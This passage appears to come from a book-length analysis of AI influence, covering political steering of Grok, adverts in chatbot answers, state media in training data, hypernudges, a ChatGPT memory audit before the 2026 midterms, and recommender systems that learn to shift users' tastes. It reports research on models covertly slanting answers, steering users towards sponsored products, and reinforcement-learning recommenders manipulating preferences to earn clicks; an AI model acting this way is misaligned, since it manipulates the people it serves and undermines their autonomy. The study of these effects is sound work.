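By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. A version for businesses that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, so the instructions seem to account for much of the slant. But they did not control Grok precisely. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times report that answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. And on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, which Musk attributed to its being "too eager to please".

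Some of the changes closely matched Musk's interests and opinions. In February 2025, users found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee and said the company had reversed the change. On another occasion, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a frequent concern of his, according to the American radio station WBUR (2025).

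Most of these cases are cruder than the bias the propaganda model describes, because someone ordered the slant. The exception is Grok 4, released that July. When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with that. This slant towards the owner seems to have arisen without an order. xAI then instructed Grok to reason independently of Musk's stated beliefs, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduces that instruction and the company's explanation (Willison (2025)).

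xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which should help outsiders spot this kind of steering. But Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear in the published history. Other developers may steer their models too, but there is less evidence about them. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little was known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on divisive issues, and that xAI seemed to be the biggest company actively taking a political stance.

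### Adverts inside answers

Chatbot companies have a strong reason to sell advertising. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million paying consumers, so only about one user in eighteen pays. In May 2025 Google extended adverts to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, and their annualised revenue reportedly reached about $100 million within six weeks.

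The same paper describes an earlier test of 23 leading models, in which the operator's instructions gently steered them towards sponsored flights. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight even though it cost about twice as much. The paper's own experiments, on twelve models, found that users could largely defeat such steering by adding a short request. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

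That defence works only if users suspect something. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that people often failed to notice personalised adverts woven into a chatbot's replies, and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed adverts. Platforms in the United States have to label adverts, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT's adverts are labelled, kept separate from its answers and do not influence them. The flight experiments show what a company could get a model to do, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT does it.

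They are also only loosely related to the second filter. Herman and Chomsky worried more about the articles around the adverts than about the adverts themselves. A newspaper that depends on airlines for income has a reason to criticise them less, and to avoid gloomy subjects that put readers off booking a holiday. Mittelstadt thought companies had an incentive to make chatbots "advertiser-friendly", and observed that chatbots tended to avoid politics. But he said this almost a year before ChatGPT carried adverts, and a company may avoid politics to prevent arguments with its users. A better test would compare a chatbot's answers about a firm's safety record before and after the firm bought adverts, alongside its answers about a similar firm that bought none.

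### Governments as suppliers of text

The evidence for the third filter, reliance on official sources, is much better. Reporters used these sources because they were cheap and plentiful, and developers of language models likewise need trillions of words of cheap text. Many independent newspapers charge for access or block the programs that collect web pages, while state media rarely do either.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much Chinese state media appears in text used to train models. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million such documents,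 or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. For documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked official sites would miss most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a small open model. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted state-controlled articles on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is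 a democratic country.

Only the added text changed in this experiment, so it shows how that text affected the model. It cannot show how much state media affects commercial models, whose training is secret. For those, Waight and colleagues compared answers across languages. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then had nine assistants judge which of two unlabelled answers favoured the Chinese government more. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75% of the time, but only about half the time when the question was not about China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models gave more flattering answers in that language where the press was less free.

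People who write in Chinese may praise China more for reasons other than state control, so the comparison between languages is weaker evidence than the training experiment. GPT-3.5 is also old, although the researchers replicated the language comparisons with the newest models available when they published. Together, the studies are good evidence that governments have influenced models they neither own nor regulate, apparently without trying to.

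English text contains little state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports that state media made up 0.19% of English pages by 2025, down from 0.36%. Among those state media pages, the share from outlets whose governments control the content rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply after 2024, mainly because independent public broadcasters began to block web crawlers. These figures use labels from 2025, which class Voice of America and other broadcasters funded by the United States as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

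Small languages are more exposed to state media, which supplied 17.8% of web pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. Controlled outlets produced more than half of these pages.

Search results can change what a model says more quickly than training can. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media and asked about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language outlets aimed at foreigners. Licensing could counter this influence. OpenAI has paid publishers such as the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp to use their articles, which brings back independent reporting but favours publishers large enough to negotiate.

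Influence that began by accident may become deliberate. In August 2026 China launched a plan to produce and export high-quality training data (Wang, 2026, *El régimen chino quiere moldear a su medida los modelos*, in the Argentine newspaper La Nación). Some developers are resisting such influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training text. They argue that Russian law has silenced one side of subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages no longer show what Russians would write if they were free to. This claim about a relevant counterfactual is probably correct, but filtering on this basis means that a developer decides which opinions the state produced.

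### Flak and the order on "woke AI"

Complaints have repeatedly changed chatbots. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people in 2024 after users publicised historically inaccurate ones, and xAI withdrew a prompt after an outcry over Grok's praise of Hitler. In April 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias. Anyone defamed by a chatbot is entitled to sue, but the settlement gave one side of American politics a say in how Meta corrects its models.

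Governments can also put pressure on AI companies by threatening to stop buying from them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. One of its examples was a model that advised against misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. xAI's training document had contained a very similar question months earlier, and the investor Marc Andreessen had talked about using such questions as a test.

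The rules that followed were fairly mild. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts and to collect documentation from vendors. The order had said that companies could meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing material such as system prompts. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that would rather maintain one model than two has a reason to apply the same requirements to the model all its customers use.

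OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in the autumn of 2025, a few months after the July order. The order may have prompted them, but Meta had already announced in April that it was trying to remove a left-leaning bias from its Llama models. Companies may also have seen the order coming, or wanted to win over conservative customers. Crenson had the same difficulty tracing influence in Gary, where US Steel's reputation discouraged complaints before the company had done anything. A researcher could make some progress by comparing versions of a model from before and after July 2025. If answers changed on the subjects the order names but not on equally divisive subjects it omits, the order or the campaign behind it would be the most likely cause.

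### Chinese rules and American assumptions

China controls chatbots more directly. Since August 2023, services offered to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites people to subvert state power. Herman and Chomsky wanted to explain bias in a country without such rules, so China is a comparison rather than an example of their model.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models. Chinese models often endorsed official positions, though recent ones other than DeepSeek's latest rarely refused to answer. They also sometimes criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and listed the kinds of organisations that had documented violations. Official Chinese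 language also appeared in the output of an American model, OpenAI's newest image model, which sometimes inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

State control therefore has a less uniform effect on models than the rules suggest. One possible reason is that Chinese developers also train on foreign text and compete for foreign customers. Developers outside China have retrained some of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba to reduce their political lean, but it still sometimes shows.

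Ozerov counted an answer as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, or sided with state authority. This is a reasonable standard for a company in a democracy that is choosing a model, but it can't reveal the assumptions of liberal democracies themselves, which are the subject of Herman and Chomsky's fifth filter. If nearly all American writers take some view of property or national security for granted, American models will repeat it and an American test will score it as neutral. To find such a view, a researcher would have to include questions written by people who don't hold it.

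### How far the analogy holds

A chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can give each user a different answer. The company that runs it has a commercial reason to allow this, because people return to a product that pleases them. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, proposed that models should adapt to the user. Answers already vary somewhat with language. In Ozerov's tests, most models gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and telling models that a company in the United States was using them generally reduced this lean. The models may be fitting their answers to the audience that the language or location implies. That kind of slant depends on the user, whereas the propaganda model predicts a slant that depends on owners and governments.

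Otto Kässi, formerly a researcher at Oxford, told Business Insider that politics was a way for Grok to stand out from other chatbots. If companies compete by courting different audiences, users can choose between slants, as newspaper readers in large cities once could. Herman and Chomsky would answer that rival papers disagreed only within limits that all their owners accepted. This may also be true of chatbots, but the finding that Grok's instructions moved its economic answers to the right, away from its rivals', shows that the limits allow some differences.

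Steering can also backfire. Bahrami (2025) accepts that AI can help create a dominant narrative, but argues that this dominance is internally unstable and does not automatically benefit the ruling elite. His argument is theoretical, but the Grok affair illustrates it. Grok's owner wanted a less progressive chatbot, got one that embarrassed him, and then had to change it again.

These findings depend on measuring slant correctly, and the measurements vary with how the models are tested. When Ozerov forced models to answer yes or no, the results changed, sometimes substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer was expected. Chinese models generally leaned less towards China when they ran inside software for coding agents. A score from one questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model leans left, or towards Beijing, in everything it does. Changes within a single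 test, such as the shift between Grok's May and July prompts, are more trustworthy because the questions stayed the same.

The filter account could also be used to explain any result. Researchers who give American chatbots political questionnaires have mostly found that the answers lean left of centre, which is surprising if rich owners filter what chatbots say. A defender can reply that shareholders lose nothing when a chatbot is liberal about abortion, and that the filters matter only where money and state power are at stake. This is plausible, but if defenders can give the same reply after every result, no evidence could count against the account, which was Polsby's complaint about false consciousness.

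To avoid this, defenders should say in advance where the slant ought to appear. If the account is right, models will treat similar misconduct differently depending on whether the culprit is an advertiser, the developer's parent company or an ally of its government. Researchers could test this by asking models matched, open-ended questions about pairs of firms and pairs of countries. If the answers were equally critical within each pair, across many developers, that would count heavily against the account. It would also count against the account if slants matched users' own opinions and stayed the same when ownership, advertising or training text changed. So far, the experiment with scripted articles has supported the sourcing filter in a test of this kind. The evidence supports the ownership filter only where the owner intervened openly, and the advertising filter, in the form Herman and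 Chomsky had in mind, remains untested.

### From slanted answers to changed readers

The studies of Grok, state media and Chinese models measured what the models produced, not what anyone believed afterwards, and no one bought a ticket in the flight experiments. The persuasion experiments show that a chatbot arguing for one side can change opinions, but occasional covert arguments over eight weeks had almost no effect. A slanted answer about Xi Jinping falls between these two cases, because users rarely ask about him, but those who do are presumably paying attention.

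Users may also allow for a bias they can see. Anyone who knows that Musk owns Grok can discount its answers about him. That is much harder when a sentence from a government script has passed through a dozen websites and appears in a chatbot's neutral summary. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, and fear that it could make state media more persuasive. They did not test this. Researchers could do so by giving three groups the same slanted answer, attributed to the government for one group, to a chatbot for another and to nobody for the third, and comparing how far each group's opinions moved.

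Even a strong slant may have little effect if it repeats what people already hear. A chatbot that had learned about the port from forty years of the cannery's newspaper would probably praise night work, but so would many of the packers, who grew up reading the same paper. Its answers might matter more to a newcomer deciding whether to work at the cannery, or to a packer's daughter who had begun to have doubts and asked the chatbot about them instead of a nurse.

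## Personalised choice settings that adjust to each user

People often take whichever option comes first or needs no effort, so anyone who arranges their options can influence them without arguing for anything. Behavioural scientists call this arrangement of options, defaults and information "choice architecture". In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any part of it that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging customers, but one who bans the cake or doubles its price is not.

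### The loop behind a hypernudge

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2016), the legal scholar Karen Yeung described a kind of nudge that adjusts to each person. Any system of control, she writes, needs a way to gather information, a target, and a way to change behaviour to meet the target. The designers of an ordinary nudge go through these steps once. For example, a council learns that cars speed past a school, decides how fast they should go and builds a speed hump, which then slows every vehicle, including ambulances.

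Google Maps repeats these steps throughout a journey, whereas a driver passes a speed hump only once. The app tracks the car and the traffic, works out the quickest route and suggests a turn. If the driver ignores the suggestion, the app makes a new one based on where the car is now. Drivers are free to disregard both the app and the hump.

A hypernudge system uses data about each choice to readjust that user's options. The designer also receives the data and can store and reuse them for other purposes. Finally, the system combines them with data on all other users to find trends, which it uses to readjust everyone's options.

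Suppose Marta asks an AI shopping assistant for something to help her sleep after night shifts. The company behind the assistant earns most from a brand of herbal sleeping pills.

| Turn | Data gathered | Target | Change to what Marta sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She looks for sleep aids at 7 a.m. | Sell her a monthly supply of pills | The pills appear above the earplugs and curtains |
| 2 | She skips the pills and buys curtains | Get her to try one packet | A suggestion to try one packet arrives at 7 a.m., when her shift ends |
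| 3 | She ignores it, but other night workers rarely remove items already in their baskets | Get one packet into her weekly order | A packet appears in her basket, with a button to remove it |

Marta leaves the packet in the basket, though the company never removed an option or changed a price. The first two changes were based on her own behaviour and the third on other people's. The company has also learned that she works nights, which it could use to sell her coffee or a loan.

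### Manipulation and consent

One of the two main charges of manipulation Yeung discusses is that designers may have bad motives. Her example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions affected what those users posted. Critics called it mass emotional manipulation. Facebook replied that it wanted to make feeds more relevant and engaging, though its chief technology officer later admitted that the company had mishandled the study.

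The other charge applies even when the motive is good. Yeung starts from a liberal view of autonomy, on which people choose for themselves when they deliberate and could justify the result by reasons they accept. Many nudges bypass this process. Marta keeps the pills because people tend to leave things as they are, and that tendency doesn't justify taking them. Yeung treats the deliberate use of such weaknesses as a form of deception. That seems too strong for the cafeteria, where everyone can see the cake, but it fits a ranked list better because users can't see what the list leaves out.

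Companies usually answer that users agreed to their terms. Yeung thinks this defence fails for several reasons. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and one study she cites estimated that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Complete notices overwhelm people, but making them short enough to read leaves out what matters. Many harms build up across hundreds of services, so nobody can judge them one agreement at a time. Companies also collect data for purposes they have not yet thought of, and users cannot consent to those in advance.

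Even valid consent to data collection is not consent to deception. Yeung imagines Facebook announcing that its feed favours the candidates the company prefers. A user who read this and stayed might have waived the right not to be deceived, but few would read it. She also compares users' consent to that of compulsive gamblers. The comparison is less convincing than her other points because she gives no evidence that most users have lost control in the same way.

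She also repeats the philosopher Luc Bovens's claim that nudges "work best in the dark", which would give companies a motive for hiding them. Later evidence suggests otherwise. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, cites several experiments in which nudges still worked after people learned about them, and *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, also reports that disclosure makes no difference. If this is right, disclosing nudges does little to harm companies or protect users. Warnings worked much better against the manipulative chatbot, when on-screen messages pointed out its tactics. This may be because people can reject an argument once they see what is wrong with it, whereas a sign explaining why the fruit is in front gives them no reason to choose something else.

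### Someone has to arrange the options

Defenders of nudging reply that some choice architecture is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front, and an assistant that lists sleep aids has to list them in some order.

Personalising choice settings can also help the people making the choices. The same nudge can help some people and harm others, which Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity. Mills describes a program that texted American high school students about applying for college financial aid. Students who hadn't started got a reminder to begin, those partway through got a reminder to finish, and those who had finished got a list of the other documents they needed.

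This is a good answer to anyone who thinks all nudging is wrong. But while the list of sleep aids has to have some order, the company doesn't have to track when Marta's shift ends or keep rearranging her options until she gives in. It could sort by price or let her choose the order. Whether personalisation serves her depends on what the company optimises for, since the same method could be used to find her the cheapest curtains.

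Mills argues that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that change over time in response to feedback, rather than a type of nudge. The text messages to students were personalised, but they changed only at fixed intervals, so he does not count them as a hypernudge. The distinction matters because a system can be hard to avoid even when each nudge in it is easy to avoid. He contrasts this with a speed hump, which does not follow the driver down the road. Marta can remove the packet in a second, but to stop the suggestions altogether she has to give up the assistant. Leaving a service is harder still when her friends are on it too.

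He adds two other burdens. First, users struggle to understand such systems, even when a company lets them adjust the settings. A user who can decide how much "similar posts" should count still doesn't know how the company measures similarity. Second, users become experimental subjects, because the system has to test things on them to find what works.

Some arithmetic shows why a system could be powerful even if each nudge is weak. Suppose every suggestion has a 5% chance of getting Marta to try the pills, whatever happened before. The chance that she has tried them after n suggestions is then

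1 − 0.95ⁿ

This probability is 5% after one suggestion and about 87% after forty. But the formula assumes that each suggestion has an independent chance of working. If Marta dislikes pills, forty suggestions will do no more than one.

### How much nudges change behaviour

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from 212 publications and reported that nudges change behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. That would be a substantial effect for such inexpensive measures, but an average of published studies is likely to be too high, because journals prefer studies that find an effect and small studies usually find one only if they overestimate it.

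*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of publication bias.

| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information, such as what other people do | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults and position | 0.58 | 0.12 |
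| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 |

For information and assistance, they found evidence that the average effect is zero. For structure, they could not tell from the data whether there is an average effect, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. They stressed that effects vary widely, and named defaults as one of the few nudges that might work reliably.

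These corrections depend on guesses about unpublished studies. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the guesswork by obtaining all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that design and test nudges for governments. The trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of published studies. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. This is the best evidence on the average nudge, and it suggests a real but small effect.

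The average effect of nudging is still disputed. *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the research blog Replication Index, notes that 91% of the estimates in Mertens's data are positive. The corrections produce an average near zero partly because they assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many nudges did harm or backfired and were never published. Perhaps most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, which would look much the same in the published data. The post also calculates that, in the correcting models, nudges that work in the intended direction have average effects of 0.26 or 0.44.

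The point about symmetry is fair, but the second calculation proves little. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, so the figures don't show that nudges work in general. An official choosing a nudge does not know in advance whether it will work.

Averages can also hide odd measurements. One study in the data found that cafeteria customers ate more when portions were larger, with an apparent effect of 3.08 standard deviations. The effect looked so large because many customers had finished their main course and so had identical scores, which left little variation. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80 standard deviations. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, examined several such studies and concluded that an average across them is meaningless.

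Later reviews have not supported the large average effect. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 effect estimates from attempts to get people to behave more sustainably without paying them, and put the probability of a zero average effect at 98.4%. Only 11 of the estimates concerned nudges in the narrow sense, and the result for those was inconclusive.

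Nudges vary in how well they work. This is a problem for a government that has to choose one, but it helps a company that can test thousands on its users and keep the few that work. The average effect reported in journals may therefore understate what a hypernudge could do.

### Nudges written by AI

The most direct test so far is a field experiment in Beijing, reported in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 233 students in university dormitories and sent them weekly reports on their electricity and hot water use for five weeks. One group got the report as text and another as an image. A third got the image plus suggestions that a language model wrote for each student, based on their profile, recent consumption and earlier replies.

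The third group cut its electricity use by 32.4% from its starting level, compared with 14.1% in the text group. The gap of 18.3 percentage points is large for a nudge. The third group's hot water savings were also greater, at 14.1% against 4.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

No group received similar suggestions without personalisation, so a standard list of tips might have worked equally well. The suggestions also told students what they could do and roughly how much it would save, which is closer to advice than to putting the fruit in front. Averaged over the weeks so far, the advantage rose from 8.4 points after the first message to 18.3 after the second, then stayed about the same. This does not support the idea that small nudges keep adding up, as they do in the formula for Marta's pills.

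Other studies are further from real life. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) analysed 1,416 questionnaires in which people looked at sample nudges and said what they intended to do. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) found that two standard techniques, framing and statements about what other people choose, still affected choices when a language model wrote them into personalised product recommendations. The model only worded the techniques that the researchers picked.

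None of these experiments tested a full hypernudge, which changes a person's options in real time to increase a company's profit. Yeung called such systems "extraordinarily powerful", but that is still a prediction. There is reason for caution about it, because personal information added at most a point to AI persuasion in the large British experiments.

### What ChatGPT's memory changed before the midterms

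ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations when it answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined this feature with invented political profiles. Researchers at Princeton University then tested it on real accounts just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, and the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports the results.

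Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. The extension submitted each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer on a scale from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

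Each question had to be repeated because ChatGPT's answer varies slightly every time. Suppose two answers with the same memory setting typically differ by 0.5 points, while an answer with memory and one without differ by 0.6. Memory then accounts for only 0.1 points. The actual effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations, and was greatest for questions about news.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. In one example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote. An answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

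Such cases were rare, and most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources overall. However, Tameez's Nieman Lab article *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) quotes a passage that describes differences in structure, including in the use of government websites.

The results are preliminary. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) republished them on 18 November with the same numbers and still warned that they might change. The sample is small, and AI judges may be biased, though their biases should largely cancel out when the same judge compares answers to the same question. The audit may also understate personalisation, because models can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

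An average shift of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale is unlikely to change many votes by itself. The shift is also only partly the result of a hypernudge in Yeung's sense, because ChatGPT gathers data and adjusts its answers to the user, but the audit contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI set a political target.

### Choices and wants

A nudge can change what people do without changing what they want, by helping them act on wants they already have. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option. The Beijing experiment fits this, since the researchers' models predicted larger savings among students who already cared more about conservation.

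*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) lists the opposite worry among the standard objections to nudging, that people's actions may stop reflecting what they really want. If Marta has pills in her basket that she doesn't want, the company has taken advantage of her. But this isn't the third dimension of power, because the company hasn't changed what she wants, and she can complain as soon as she notices.

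A researcher could remove the nudge to test whether it changed what a person wants or only what they chose. If Marta stops ordering the pills, the assistant had only steered her choice. If she keeps ordering them, she may have come to want them, formed a habit, or found that they help. Three months after the Beijing experiment, students said they had mostly kept up their savings. But the savings were self-reported, and the students may just have learned which appliances to switch off.

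Steering is more likely to change wants when it affects what people read. In the mid-2010s, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, so Facebook's ranking largely determined which posts they saw. In Chen and Yang's censorship experiment, a few months of encouragement to read foreign news gave students a lasting interest in it.

ChatGPT's memory may strengthen opinions instead of replacing them, because it moves answers towards what users already think. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the Princeton researchers Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths on "a feedback loop where users become increasingly confident". The audit did not measure whether its participants became more confident. Yeung fears that years of tailored surroundings wear away people's ability to form their own character and goals, a change too slow for a five-week experiment to test.

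By steering Marta's purchases, her assistant could also affect what she wants. Each time she says she is tired, it offers her something to buy. After a few years, she may see tiredness as something to fix by buying things, and never ask whether the cannery could run fewer night shifts. If she would otherwise have objected to the shifts, the assistant has helped prevent a conflict with her employer, even though the company that runs the assistant only wanted to sell pills.

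## How systems shift preferences without being told to

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, can also change what people want as a side effect. Computer scientists have worked out when changing a person's tastes gets a system more clicks. In those cases, a system trained only to get clicks may change the person's tastes, although nobody told it to.

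### Why changing a taste can pay

Let θ(t) stand for a user's preferences at time t, and a(t) for the content the system shows. Content can change preferences, so

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t))

where f describes how this user reacts. The system's reward is the number of clicks, which depends on the content and on the user's current preferences. Nothing in the reward counts for or against a change in θ.

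Suppose a video app can show Marta football highlights (A) or angry clips about unions (B). A gets 0.5 clicks in every round. B gets only 0.4 in the first round because she finds the clip rather dull, but watching it makes her want more, so B gets 0.8 in each later round.

| Rounds played | Total clicks from A | Total clicks from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 |

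A short-sighted system, which counts only the next click, picks A. A far-sighted one, which adds up clicks over ten rounds, picks B, and looking two rounds ahead would be enough for it to do so. The app gathers data and adjusts to Marta as a hypernudge does, but nobody has set out to change her opinion of unions, and the app's owners may have no view on them.

Companies can build far-sighted systems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. YouTube and Meta had worked on such recommenders by 2022.

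### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, called the problem "user tampering". A recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. Lukes needed a relevant counterfactual like this one, and a researcher can run this one in a simulation.

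In one simulation, a recommender system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Studies of Twitter had suggested that posts from the other side can harden people's opinions, so the simulation assumed that seeing opponents' posts made these users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

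The trained system used about a quarter of the session to infer which side a user was on. For another quarter, it showed mostly posts from the opposing side, although users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half collecting clicks from users who had become more partisan. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users alike. Centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, mostly got centrist posts.

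Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users' opinions to harden, so the simulation is not evidence that real people react this way. It does show that a system trained in the standard way can learn to exploit such a reaction if it exists. Tampering earned few extra clicks. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most successful source earned about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this worrying because repeated training runs settled on tampering anyway. It is also mildly encouraging, since a company could have avoided tampering while losing few clicks.

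In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who were easier to serve if they had certain tastes, because those tastes made their choices more predictable. A far-sighted recommender pushed nearly everyone towards one such taste. A short-sighted one pushed in the same direction, but less strongly.

They scored users' choices against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained versions of the system whose reward included all three scores, which penalises changing users' tastes.

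| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system was the best of the four on the usual measure, engagement at the time, but worthless when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty largely solved this but reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by about 30%, leaving it below even the plain short-sighted one. A company that wanted clicks would have little reason to adopt the penalty.

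A real platform can observe clicks but not tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer users' tastes from past clicks and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model correctly ranked the far-sighted systems with and without the penalty. But it overestimated how well the more harmful one would do, in one test predicting a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a forecast might therefore approve a recommender it should reject.

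### Why looking less far ahead is only a partial cure

Two years later, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) considered a user who has two possible tastes and can never change back after switching. They proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch if the best average reward is higher after it than without it. Marta's case meets this condition, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

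One remedy is to make systems optimize only for short-term results. This removes the incentive to change people's tastes when the benefit would come later, but some harmful influence brings immediate gains. A misleading headline gets a click today and loses the site some trust next month, and a system that doesn't count that later loss will keep using such headlines. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring optimization over longer periods.

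### Why every penalty needs a baseline

Designers who want to penalise changes in a user's taste have to choose a reference taste to compare the new one with. One method takes the value of everything the user chose according to her current taste, subtracts its value according to the reference taste, and uses the difference as the penalty.

If we use Marta's original taste as the reference, a union clip is worth 0.4 in every round, or 4.0 over ten rounds. The penalty on B is the difference between its total of 7.6 and this 4.0, which is 3.6. Subtracting the penalty leaves B with 4.0, so showing A every time is better, with a total of 5.0.

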